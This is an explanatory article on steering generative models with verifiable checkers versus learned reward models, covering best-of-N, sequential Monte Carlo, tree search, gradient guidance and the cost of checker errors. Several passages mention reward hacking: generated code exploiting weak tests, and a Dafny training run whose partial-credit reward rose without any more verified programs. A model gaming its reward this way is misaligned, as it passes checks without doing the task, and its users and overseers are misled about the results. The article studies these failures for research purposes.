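# Verifiable and learned rewards in reward-guided generation

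## What is a reward, and what makes one verifiable?

Reward-guided generation methods aim to improve the outputs of a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, without retraining it. The model produces candidate outputs, and a computer assigns each one a number, called a reward. The method then uses these rewards to decide what the user receives. A reward can come from a program that checks the output, for instance by running generated code, or from a second neural network trained to predict how much people would like the output.

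For a given prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Each output is a draw from that distribution, so asking a language model the same question twice often gives different results. If each draw has a 20% chance of containing a correct solution to some problem, 24 draws will include at least one correct solution more than 99% of the time. The remaining problem is recognising it. Steering means using a reward at generation time to choose, reweight or alter such draws. The model being steered is called the base model, and its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, stay fixed. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classifies much of this work as "test-time scaling", meaning the use of extra computation when the model answers.

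Reinforcement learning can use the same reward to change the model's weights, so that the model then produces high-scoring outputs without further scoring. Steering requires scoring again for every prompt, and its effect ends when the scoring stops.

### True reward and proxy reward

The word "reward" covers two quantities. The true reward is how good an output is by the standard the user cares about. The proxy reward is the computable score that a method optimises in its place. If a user asks for a sorting function, for example, the true reward is whether it sorts every list correctly, and a proxy could be whether it sorts twenty test lists correctly. A function that passes those twenty tests but crashes on an empty list is a false positive, meaning a bad output that the proxy accepts or scores highly.

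Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set up the problem in these terms. Their algorithm designer never observes the true reward $r^*$ and works from an estimate $\hat r$. They measure the quality of the estimate by its average squared error over the outputs $y$ that the base model $\pi$ itself produces for a prompt $x$:

$$\varepsilon^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

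Because $\varepsilon^2$ is an average, it can be small even when $\hat r$ is badly wrong on a few outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, and $\hat r$ is off by a full point on one output in ten thousand and exact on the rest, then $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.0001. A method that searches for high scores may still select the output with the wrong score.

The true reward depends on the user. Huang and colleagues give passing a unit test suite as an example of a true reward. That is right for a contestant on a coding leaderboard, whose goal is to pass, but the same test suite is a proxy for the person who has to run the code next year.

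### How a reward model learns from comparisons

No program can compute whether a reply is helpful or a paragraph well written, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, human or machine, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a network, called a reward model, to thousands of these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single number, $r(x,y)$.

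The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability over the data. Suppose the network gives one response a score of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The formula turns the gap of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that the annotator picks the first response. If the annotator did pick it, the loss on this pair is only 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the annotator picked the other response, the loss is 1.70 and training strongly pushes the first score down and the second up.

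The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. So a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. Given eight bad answers, a reward model will still rank one of them highest, and its training doesn't define any score as "good enough".

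The comparisons also give only partial information about an annotator's preferences. In Zhao's example, an annotator compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the one that is cautious about what is uncertain to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. We can't tell from that choice how much weight the annotator gave to caution relative to brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers. The network has to estimate what the comparisons leave out, so Zhao treats the Bradley-Terry fit as a local approximation whose scores are extrapolations far from the labelled examples.

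LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how quickly a reward model becomes less accurate as it extrapolates beyond its training data. They took a reward model for English summaries and translated the test material into French, Spanish and German. On the English originals, the model agreed with the human choice in 72.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Translating only the source texts lowered agreement by two points. Translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%, without a matching fall in the model's confidence. The larger drop for summaries is a problem for steering, because steering changes the outputs.

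The model in that experiment was small and is now old, but newer ones still struggle when the criteria for a good response change. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave 24 reward models sets of four responses in different styles, with a prompt that made only one of them appropriate. For example, the appropriate response might be a terse legal definition of armed robbery rather than a chatty explanation for teenagers. The highest score on pairs was 70%. When models had to pick the right response from all four, which is closer to what steering requires, the highest score was 49%, against 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li designed these prompts to be discriminating, and the mistakes are about style more than fact, so the figures do not carry over to tasks such as spotting a wrong proof. They do suggest caution about the accuracy that developers report on held-out comparisons. *When In-Distribution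 Gains Fail* (2026) points out that such a test measures whether the network learned the preferences in its own data source, not whether those preferences remain useful for other prompts and response styles.

### What a program can settle

A verifiable reward is a proxy reward that a fixed program, called the checker, computes by checking the output. A checker differs from a reward model in that one can write down beforehand what its acceptance implies, such as "this function returned the expected result on these twenty inputs", whereas no comparable statement exists for a reward model's score of 3.1. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, stresses that a checker is deterministic and takes little compute, but a small neural network with frozen weights can have both properties too.

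Most checkers can also reject every candidate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. With verification, a method can keep sampling until a candidate passes, and report failure if none does.

The rewards in common use differ in how much a pass guarantees. The table runs roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

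| Reward | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
| Exact-answer match | The final answer equals the stored answer | Whether the reasoning is sound and the stored answer right |
| Unit tests | The code gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Every other input, and qualities such as security |
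| Simulator or numerical evaluator | The output earns this score under the programmed rules or equations | Whether those rules match the real system or the user's goal |
| Language-model judge with a reference answer | A model classed the output as agreeing with a known answer | Whether the model misread either one |
| Language-model judge without a reference | A model rated the output as good | Whether it is correct |
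| Preference reward model | The output outscored its rivals on a network fitted to past choices | Whether any of the rivals was good, and whether the fit holds for outputs of this kind |

The first four rows are programs, and the rest are networks. The rows are ordered by the strength of their guarantees, which is a poor guide to their usefulness. For example, a thorough test suite is more useful than a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

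That last possibility is a practical concern in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning that they produce no false positives, but this holds only for the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses that the kernel does not certify the translation from the informal problem into Lean. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) lists ways the translation can go wrong, including an omitted hypothesis, a wrongly encoded function and a weakened conclusion. In the extreme case, the hypotheses contradict one another and the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion. A reader also has to know which axioms a proof relies on and whether it contains unfinished placeholders. *A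 Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) reports separate checks for both in its work on a theorem in geometry.

The remaining human task is to read a page of definitions and theorems, which is much less work than refereeing a proof and is worth doing to avoid having to trust the proof. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the researchers wrote their Lean code with an AI assistant and then reviewed the statements themselves, while the kernel checked each proof step.

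Matching a final answer against a stored one is simpler, but it produces both false negatives and false positives. In an example from V and colleagues, a rule that compares text rejects "120 minutes" because the stored answer is "2 hours". Stroebl and colleagues note that further sampling can often repair such false negatives. False positives are harder to notice, because a derivation with two errors that cancel still gets full marks. Exact matching also needs the answer in advance. Researchers have the answers to their test problems, but a user with a new question normally does not, so the check is often unavailable in use. Some problems do not need a stored answer because the candidate can be tested directly, as when one checks a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors.

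One advantage of unit tests is that someone can write them without having written the program. But they check only a sample of the program's behaviour, and Stroebl and colleagues found a lot of generated code that passed a benchmark's standard tests but failed a more extensive set.

A program can also give points to output that fails the check. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a Dafny training run in which code that compiled but failed verification received partial credit, so the average reward could rise without any increase in verified programs. The gap between a proxy like this and the goal depends on what the program measures. Verma rates the gap as low for mathematical answers and for the overlap between a predicted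 and a correct box in an image, but high for filling in web forms, where a program may give points for intermediate steps.

A language-model judge with a reference answer can recognise that 120 minutes is 2 hours, but acceptance then depends on how a network interprets the two texts. Without the reference, the judge has to work out what is correct, and small changes in procedure greatly affect its accuracy. Zhou and Li used the same 7-billion-parameter model as a judge in several ways. It put the right response ahead in 44% of pairs when it scored each response separately, and in 58% when it ranked them as a list. Their measure counts ties as misses, which helps explain how a judge can score below 50%.

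### Two meanings of "verifier"

Papers often use the word "verifier" for both programs and networks, which blurs the line between them. V and colleagues apply it to everything from hand-written rules to fine-tuned language models. Lambert traces outcome reward models, which are networks that predict whether a solution will turn out correct, to a 2021 paper on grade-school mathematics that called its networks verifiers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) even discusses learned reward models under the heading "Verifiable Reward". Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary can be unclear. The sentence "accuracy improves with a verifier" could mean that the verifier ran the code or that it predicted the code would run. Calling the programs "checkers" and the networks "reward models" avoids this ambiguity.

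### The claim that steering needs a verifiable reward

The distinction matters because of a widespread view that optimising against a checker is safe and optimising against a learned score is not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a strong version of this view for reinforcement learning, arguing that a deterministic checker has no reward-model error and so leaves no flawed reward model to exploit. Lambert argues that over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, is unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. Both discuss training, but the reasoning extends naturally to steering, which selects for the same scores, and leads to the claim that steering needs a verifiable reward.

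The claim could be wrong if learned rewards are sufficient. A reward model that orders 70% of pairs correctly is informative, and a method that chooses among a handful of ordinary outputs may never reach outputs whose scores are unreliable. Experiments are needed to determine how far a method can optimize a learned reward before it reaches such outputs.

It could also be wrong because verifiable rewards fail too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* itself acknowledges that a solution can pass the check without being correct, as when code exploits weak tests, and calls this the only failure mode. Verma writes, after many training runs with program-computed rewards, that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable".

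## How do steering methods use the reward?

Whether a verifiable reward is enough for steering depends partly on the steering method. Best-of-N, the simplest method, needs only a score for each finished output, which a unit test suite can provide. Test suites normally don't score unfinished outputs, which beam search also requires, or show how a slight change to the output would change the score, which gradient guidance requires.

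### The distribution that steering aims for

Most steering methods aim, exactly or roughly, for the same distribution over outputs. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, build their review of the field around it. It multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

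$$p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Researchers call $p_\beta$ the tilted distribution. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Smaller values of $\beta$ give the reward more influence.

Suppose a bakery wants a two-word slogan, the base model can produce only four, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 3.

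| Slogan | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 2 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh bread | 0.50 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Warm bread | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Warm hearth | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fresh start | 0.05 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

For "Fresh start" at β = 2, multiplying the base probability of 0.05 by $e^{3/2}$ gives 0.224. The results for all four slogans sum to 1.626, so "Fresh start" gets a probability of 0.224/1.626, or 14%. At β = 0.5, the factor is $e^6$, about 403, and its probability rises to 65%. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring slogan approaches 1. For very large β, the probabilities are close to the base model's.

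The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all distributions $p$ over outputs, it is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ equals the base model's distribution, and it grows as $p$ concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely produces. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In the bakery example, steering at β = 2 raises the average reward from 0.75 to 1.22 at a KL divergence of 0.12 nats, while β = 0.5 raises it to 2.55 at 1.65 nats. The KL term keeps steered outputs close to the base model's learned distribution of natural text, images or proteins.

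The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores does not affect steering, because a constant added to every score appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. The scale does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward by a parameter λ instead of dividing it by β, so a larger λ means stronger steering.

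With four slogans, $Z(x)$ is the sum of four numbers. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To pick the next token from the tilted distribution, a program would have to add up the weights of every possible continuation, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 200 tokens still to write, there are $10^{1000}$ possible continuations.

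### Methods that score finished outputs

Best-of-N avoids this sum by drawing N complete outputs from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward.

```
best_of_N(prompt, N):
    for i = 1 to N:
        y[i] = a complete output drawn from the base model
        s[i] = reward(prompt, y[i])
    return the y[i] with the highest s[i]
```

Only the ranking of the scores matters. With N = 4, the bakery gets "Fresh start" if at least one of the four draws produces it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

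A short calculation shows how far best-of-N moves from the base model. Rank all possible outputs by reward and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the position of a draw in that ranking. For a single draw from the base model, $u$ is uniform. The highest of N such draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Since $e^{5.9}$ is about 370, best-of-1,000 is typically a few hundred times as likely as the base model to produce the output it returns. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in N adds only about 2.3 nats.

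*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. It also proves that the formula is accurate when the N draws are unlikely to contain duplicates, as with long texts. The bakery's draws often repeat, so the exact value for N = 4 is lower than the formula gives, at 0.57 nats.

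For pass/fail rewards, the formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. By the same reasoning, if a checker accepts a fraction $p$ of the base model's outputs, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/p)$, because further candidates have no effect once one has passed. Ties are rare with a learned score, so a new candidate can still replace the current best after a thousand draws.

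Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and returns one at random, choosing the $i$-th with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. Suppose the bakery's four draws are "Fresh bread", "Warm bread" twice and "Warm hearth". Best-of-N always returns "Warm hearth", whereas soft best-of-N at β = 2 returns it 39% of the time. Relying less on the top score may help when that score is wrong. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/N$. To guarantee a divergence of no more than 0.1 nats, 14 draws are enough at β = 0.5, but β = 0.1 takes about 55,000. Strong steering towards rare outputs takes many draws because the base model first has to produce them.

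Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant that keeps the deterministic choice and instead randomises N by adding one to a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the base model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the method closely approximates the tilted distribution. At the same average reward, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's.

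Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution. It generates outputs one at a time, accepts each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and gives the user the first accepted output. The bakery would need 13 draws on average at β = 0.5 and fewer than three at β = 2. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of draws needed grows with the largest factor by which steering raises any output's probability. At β = 0.5, that factor is 13, because the probability of "Fresh start" rises from 0.05 to 0.65.

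Rejection sampling requires the maximum reward, $r_{\max}$, which is unknown for a Bradley-Terry reward model. A checker avoids this problem because it only accepts or rejects. The accepted outputs follow the base model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass, and each takes $1/p$ draws on average, where $p$ is the probability that a draw from the base model passes.

### Methods that score unfinished outputs

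A toy problem from Rohatgi and colleagues shows why it can help to use the reward before the text is complete. A model writes a string of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and the checker accepts only strings without a c. A string of 100 letters passes with probability $(2/3)^{100}$, so rejection sampling on whole strings would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. Checking each letter as it is written and redrawing every c takes about 150 letters in total.

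Here a glance at the fragment shows whether it can still pass. The worth of a fragment usually depends on what follows, and a value function expresses this as an average over the ways in which the base model might finish. The tilted distribution calls for this particular average:

$$V(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{1:h}\big]$$

where $y_{1:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of the output. Token-by-token reweighting multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the value of the fragment that would result, and then draws from the rescaled probabilities:

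$$p_\beta(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \propto \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\, V(x, y_{1:h})$$

If $V$ is exact, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. The hard sum over continuations has moved into $V$.

Because of the exponential inside $V$, a fragment with a lower average reward can have a higher value. After "Fresh", the bakery's base model nearly always continues with "bread", so the average reward is only 0.27, compared with 1.33 after "Warm". Yet at β = 0.5, $V$ is 38 for "Fresh" and 23 for "Warm", because the occasional "Fresh start" outweighs many poor results. Steering should therefore raise the probability of "Fresh" from 55% to 67%, whereas at β = 2 it should lower that probability to 45%. A network trained to predict the average reward would rate "Warm" higher at both values of β.

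Nobody has the exact $V$ for a realistic task, but it can be estimated by letting the base model finish the fragment several times and averaging the rewards, or by training a network on many such completions. A shortcut that needs less computation is to apply an ordinary reward model to the fragment itself. However, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give fragments arbitrary scores. In the extreme case, it gives every fragment zero until the last token, so steering changes only that token. They instead train the reward model on fragments, treating the beginning of a preferred response as better than the beginning of a rejected one.

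The amount of computation is another obstacle. Typical implementations consider only the most probable next tokens, but they call the reward model for each one at every position. Rashid, Wu and colleagues reduce this to one call per position with a network that scores all candidate tokens together (*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, 2025).

**Beam search** ordinarily keeps the partial texts to which the base model assigns the highest probability. The step-level version used for steering works with larger pieces, such as a line of code or a sentence of a proof, and keeps the partial texts with the highest estimated value. This estimate often comes from a process reward model, a network trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution.

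```
beam_search(prompt, K, M):
    beams = K copies of the empty output
    until every beam is finished:
        candidates = the finished beams
        for each unfinished beam:
            draw M possible next steps from the base model
            add the M extended versions to candidates
        beams = the K candidates with the highest value
    return the beam with the highest value
```

With K = M = 4 and solutions of 20 steps, the base model writes as much text as in best-of-16, but the method needs 320 scores instead of 16. The extra scores let it stop extending solutions that have started badly. Beirami and colleagues report that a related method, which applies best-of-N to successive blocks of text, generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples.

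The search can permanently discard a fragment that would have led to the best output. A bakery that kept a single beam and ranked fragments by average reward would choose "Warm" and could no longer reach "Fresh start", its highest-scoring slogan. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even with an exact value function, methods designed to maximise the reward can end with a lower reward than methods designed to sample.

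**Sequential Monte Carlo** reduces this risk by making the selection random. It keeps K partial outputs, called particles. In each round it extends every particle by a step from the base model and multiplies the particle's weight by $V_{\text{new}}/V_{\text{old}}$, the ratio of its value after the step to its value before. When the weights become very uneven, it draws K replacements from the current particles in proportion to their weights, then resets the weights to be equal. This copies promising partial outputs and drops others. With four particles weighted 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the first receives 2.4 copies on average and the last 0.4.

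The method uses ratios because the intermediate values cancel when the ratios are multiplied over all the steps. This leaves only the final $e^{r/\beta}$ and a constant, which is the weight that the tilted distribution requires. So with enough particles, the method reaches the right distribution even if the intermediate values are rough, provided that the last weight uses the reward of the finished output. Rough values increase the number of particles needed.

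Copying also reduces variety. Uehara and colleagues warn that particles can become near-duplicates when β is small, and in that case they recommend choosing separately among each particle's possible extensions. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries new endings for low-scoring duplicates and uses trial completions to decide whether to keep them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method solved 87.8% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, more than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

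Early rewards are useful only if they predict the final reward. *SMC-ITA* (2026), which steers a model that generates sound for silent video, found that rewards computed early in generation correlated only weakly with the final one. Running the model a few steps ahead before computing the reward improved the correlation. Beam search and sequential Monte Carlo both outperformed best-of-N at larger computing budgets.

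**Monte Carlo tree search** can return to fragments that it left earlier. *AdverMCTS* (2026) divides the algorithm into four phases, which it repeats until the budget runs out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, apply them to programs as follows:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the empty program, follow the tree one token at a time. At each branch, prefer tokens that have led to good programs, tokens that the search has rarely tried, and tokens that the base model finds probable.
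2. *Expansion.* At the end of the path, add the most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. *Simulation.* Let the base model complete the program, run it on the public test cases, and record the fraction that pass.
4. *Backpropagation.* Update every fragment along the path, so that each stores the best pass rate found among its completions.

A program fragment has no pass rate of its own, so tree search uses simulation to complete the fragment, then scores it by the completed program's pass rate on an ordinary test suite. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to replace every letter of a word with an x. Sampling whole programs and filtering them yielded at best a program that passed 22% of the tests, while tree search found one that passed them all. *From Token to Line* (2025) extends its tree one line of code at a time and also has to complete each fragment before testing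 it.

A good fragment can still look bad if its one trial completion happens to fail, but repeated visits gradually correct this. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same four phases to image generation and keeps the results of every earlier run in the tree. Its search matched the rewards of best-of-N on text-to-image tasks with up to five times less computation.

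### Gradient guidance

Diffusion models generate images, molecules and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, typically 50 to 1,000. When the data are continuous numbers, such as pixel values, a steering method can adjust the unfinished output directly instead of choosing among several versions of it.

Each step of the base model draws the next, less noisy version from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient guidance moves the mean to

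$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\, \nabla v(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $v = \beta \log V$ is the value function on the scale of the reward. The gradient $\nabla v$ gives the rate at which $v$ rises as each pixel's number increases. If a pixel has mean 0.40, variance 0.01 and gradient 5, and β = 1, guidance moves the mean to 0.45.

The formula follows from the tilted distribution. Over a small enough step, $v$ is approximately linear, and multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function only shifts its mean. Researchers call the method classifier guidance when the reward comes from a classifier, such as a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a dog.

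To estimate $v$, most implementations have the diffusion model predict the finished image in one step, score the prediction, and compute the gradient through both networks. Jain and colleagues found that such predictions are fairly accurate near the end of generation but close to random at the start.

The reward must therefore respond smoothly to small changes, but a pass/fail program does not. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite non-differentiable and black-box rewards as a reason to use sequential Monte Carlo instead. Uehara and colleagues give physics simulators that score candidate molecules as an example of such rewards.

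Some verifiable rewards have gradients. In inpainting, where a model fills in the missing part of an image, a fixed formula can measure the squared difference between the generated image and the known pixels. If the reward has no gradient, Uehara and colleagues suggest using the gradient of a learned approximation to propose the next step, then correcting the result using sequential Monte Carlo with more accurate, non-differentiable scores.

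Text consists of discrete tokens, so a program cannot adjust a word by a small amount. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) instead uses the gradient of a reward model to choose a token to insert. It does this when the base model is very uncertain about what comes next, then lets the model continue from the inserted token. The method repeats this several times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

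### What a checker can supply

Most checkers score only finished outputs. A sorting function missing its last line will fail its tests even if the lines so far are correct, and exact-answer matching can't be used until the model has given an answer. Methods that steer generation before the output is finished therefore have to estimate the final reward, using trial completions or a trained network, even when the final check is exact.

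One exception is VerMCTS, a tree search described in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) that runs a logical checker on the partial program at every node. Such a checker can stop the search from building on a faulty fragment, but even if a fragment passes, the base model may not finish the program correctly.

| Method | What it needs from the reward | Can a pass/fail program supply it? |
|---|---|---|
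| Best-of-N | A ranking of finished outputs | Yes, but it cannot rank outputs that all pass |
| Soft best-of-N | Scores for finished outputs, on a meaningful scale | Yes, but the lottery may return an output that failed |
| Rejection sampling | Scores for finished outputs and the highest possible score | Yes: the first output that passes is the answer |
| Token-by-token reweighting | A value for each candidate next token | Rarely: most tasks need an estimate |
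| Step-level beam search | A value for each candidate step | Rarely, though it can make the final choice |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A value whenever it updates the weights, and a score at the end | Only the final score: earlier weights need an estimate |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Scores for completed versions of each fragment | Yes, once the base model has completed the fragment |
| Gradient guidance | The gradient of a value for the unfinished output | No: it needs a differentiable formula or a learned estimate |

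## What does more search buy when the reward is an exact check?

Best-of-N and rejection sampling can both use a pass/fail checker directly. Suppose that the checker is exact, meaning that it accepts every correct output and rejects every incorrect one. Suppose also that each draw from the base model is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. A search over N draws fails only if all N are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability of returning a correct output is therefore

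$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each draw solves a problem with probability $p$, each extra draw multiplies the chance that all draws fail by $1-p$. The chance of at least one success therefore never falls as the number of draws N grows, though it stays at zero if $p$ is zero. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries ($p = 0.01$), the chance of success is 9.6% with 10 draws, 63.4% with 100 and 99.996% with 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ draws, or 299 when $p = 0.01$. Over-optimisation cannot occur, because the proxy reward and the true reward are the same.

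### What checker errors cost

A checker that wrongly rejects some correct outputs mostly makes the search longer, because the outputs it accepts are still correct. If it rejects half of the correct outputs at random, the effective value of $p$ drops from 0.01 to 0.005, and the search needs 200 draws instead of 100 to have a 63% chance of finding a correct output that passes.

Drawing more outputs does not make up for a checker that accepts wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones, and each draw is correct with probability $p = 0.01$. In 10,000 draws, about 100 correct outputs pass, and so do about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. A user who receives a passing output at random gets a wrong one about half the time, and the same would be true with a million draws. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that false positives lower the success rate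 by at most the number of draws times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong outputs. If that rate is one in 10,000, a search over 10 draws loses at most 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 draws, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers can substantially reduce the number of problems solved when the search has few attempts. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which a language model judged the proposed fixes. With only one fix available per bug, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only the fixes the judge approved solved 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good fix that the judge rejected.

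### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling mainly by measuring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. They drew 10,000 independent solutions per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The problems came from four sets: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal statements to prove in Lean, and programming contests (CodeContests). On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, made 250 attempts to fix each reported bug in real software.

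Coverage rose on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Even very weak models improved. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. In 10,000 tries, a model may sometimes match the stored answer by luck, and an exact-answer check would count this as a success. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's correct GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90%. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess is much less likely, none of the Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

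In the experiments, the checks also rejected some correct answers, and drawing more samples could not fix this. One GSM8K problem had an incorrect stored answer, and it was the only problem in the set that the larger Llama never "solved". In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct, often because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. A model can still pass such tests, but only by producing the accepted output.

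### Coverage without a checker

Coverage is useful only if the method can identify a correct sample. Proof checkers and tests did this for the Lean and software tasks. For the word problems, Brown and colleagues measured coverage by comparing every sample with the stored answer, then tried three ways of choosing a sample without using the stored answer: a majority vote, the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. With the smaller Llama on MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from the three selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

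Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting stalls in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With more samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Fifty samples have a 99.5% chance of including the correct answer, but the wrong one will nearly always win the vote. A single sample is therefore more likely to be right on this problem than a vote over thousands.

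A reward model could in principle find the rare correct answer, but only by scoring it above thousands of wrong ones. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap for a learned selection method on hard geometry problems.

| Source | Task | Samples per problem | Coverage | Accuracy when choosing without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | MATH | 100 → 10,000 | 82.9% → 98.4% | 40.5% → 41.4% (best of three methods) |
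| Bay and Yearick | GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% (vote) |
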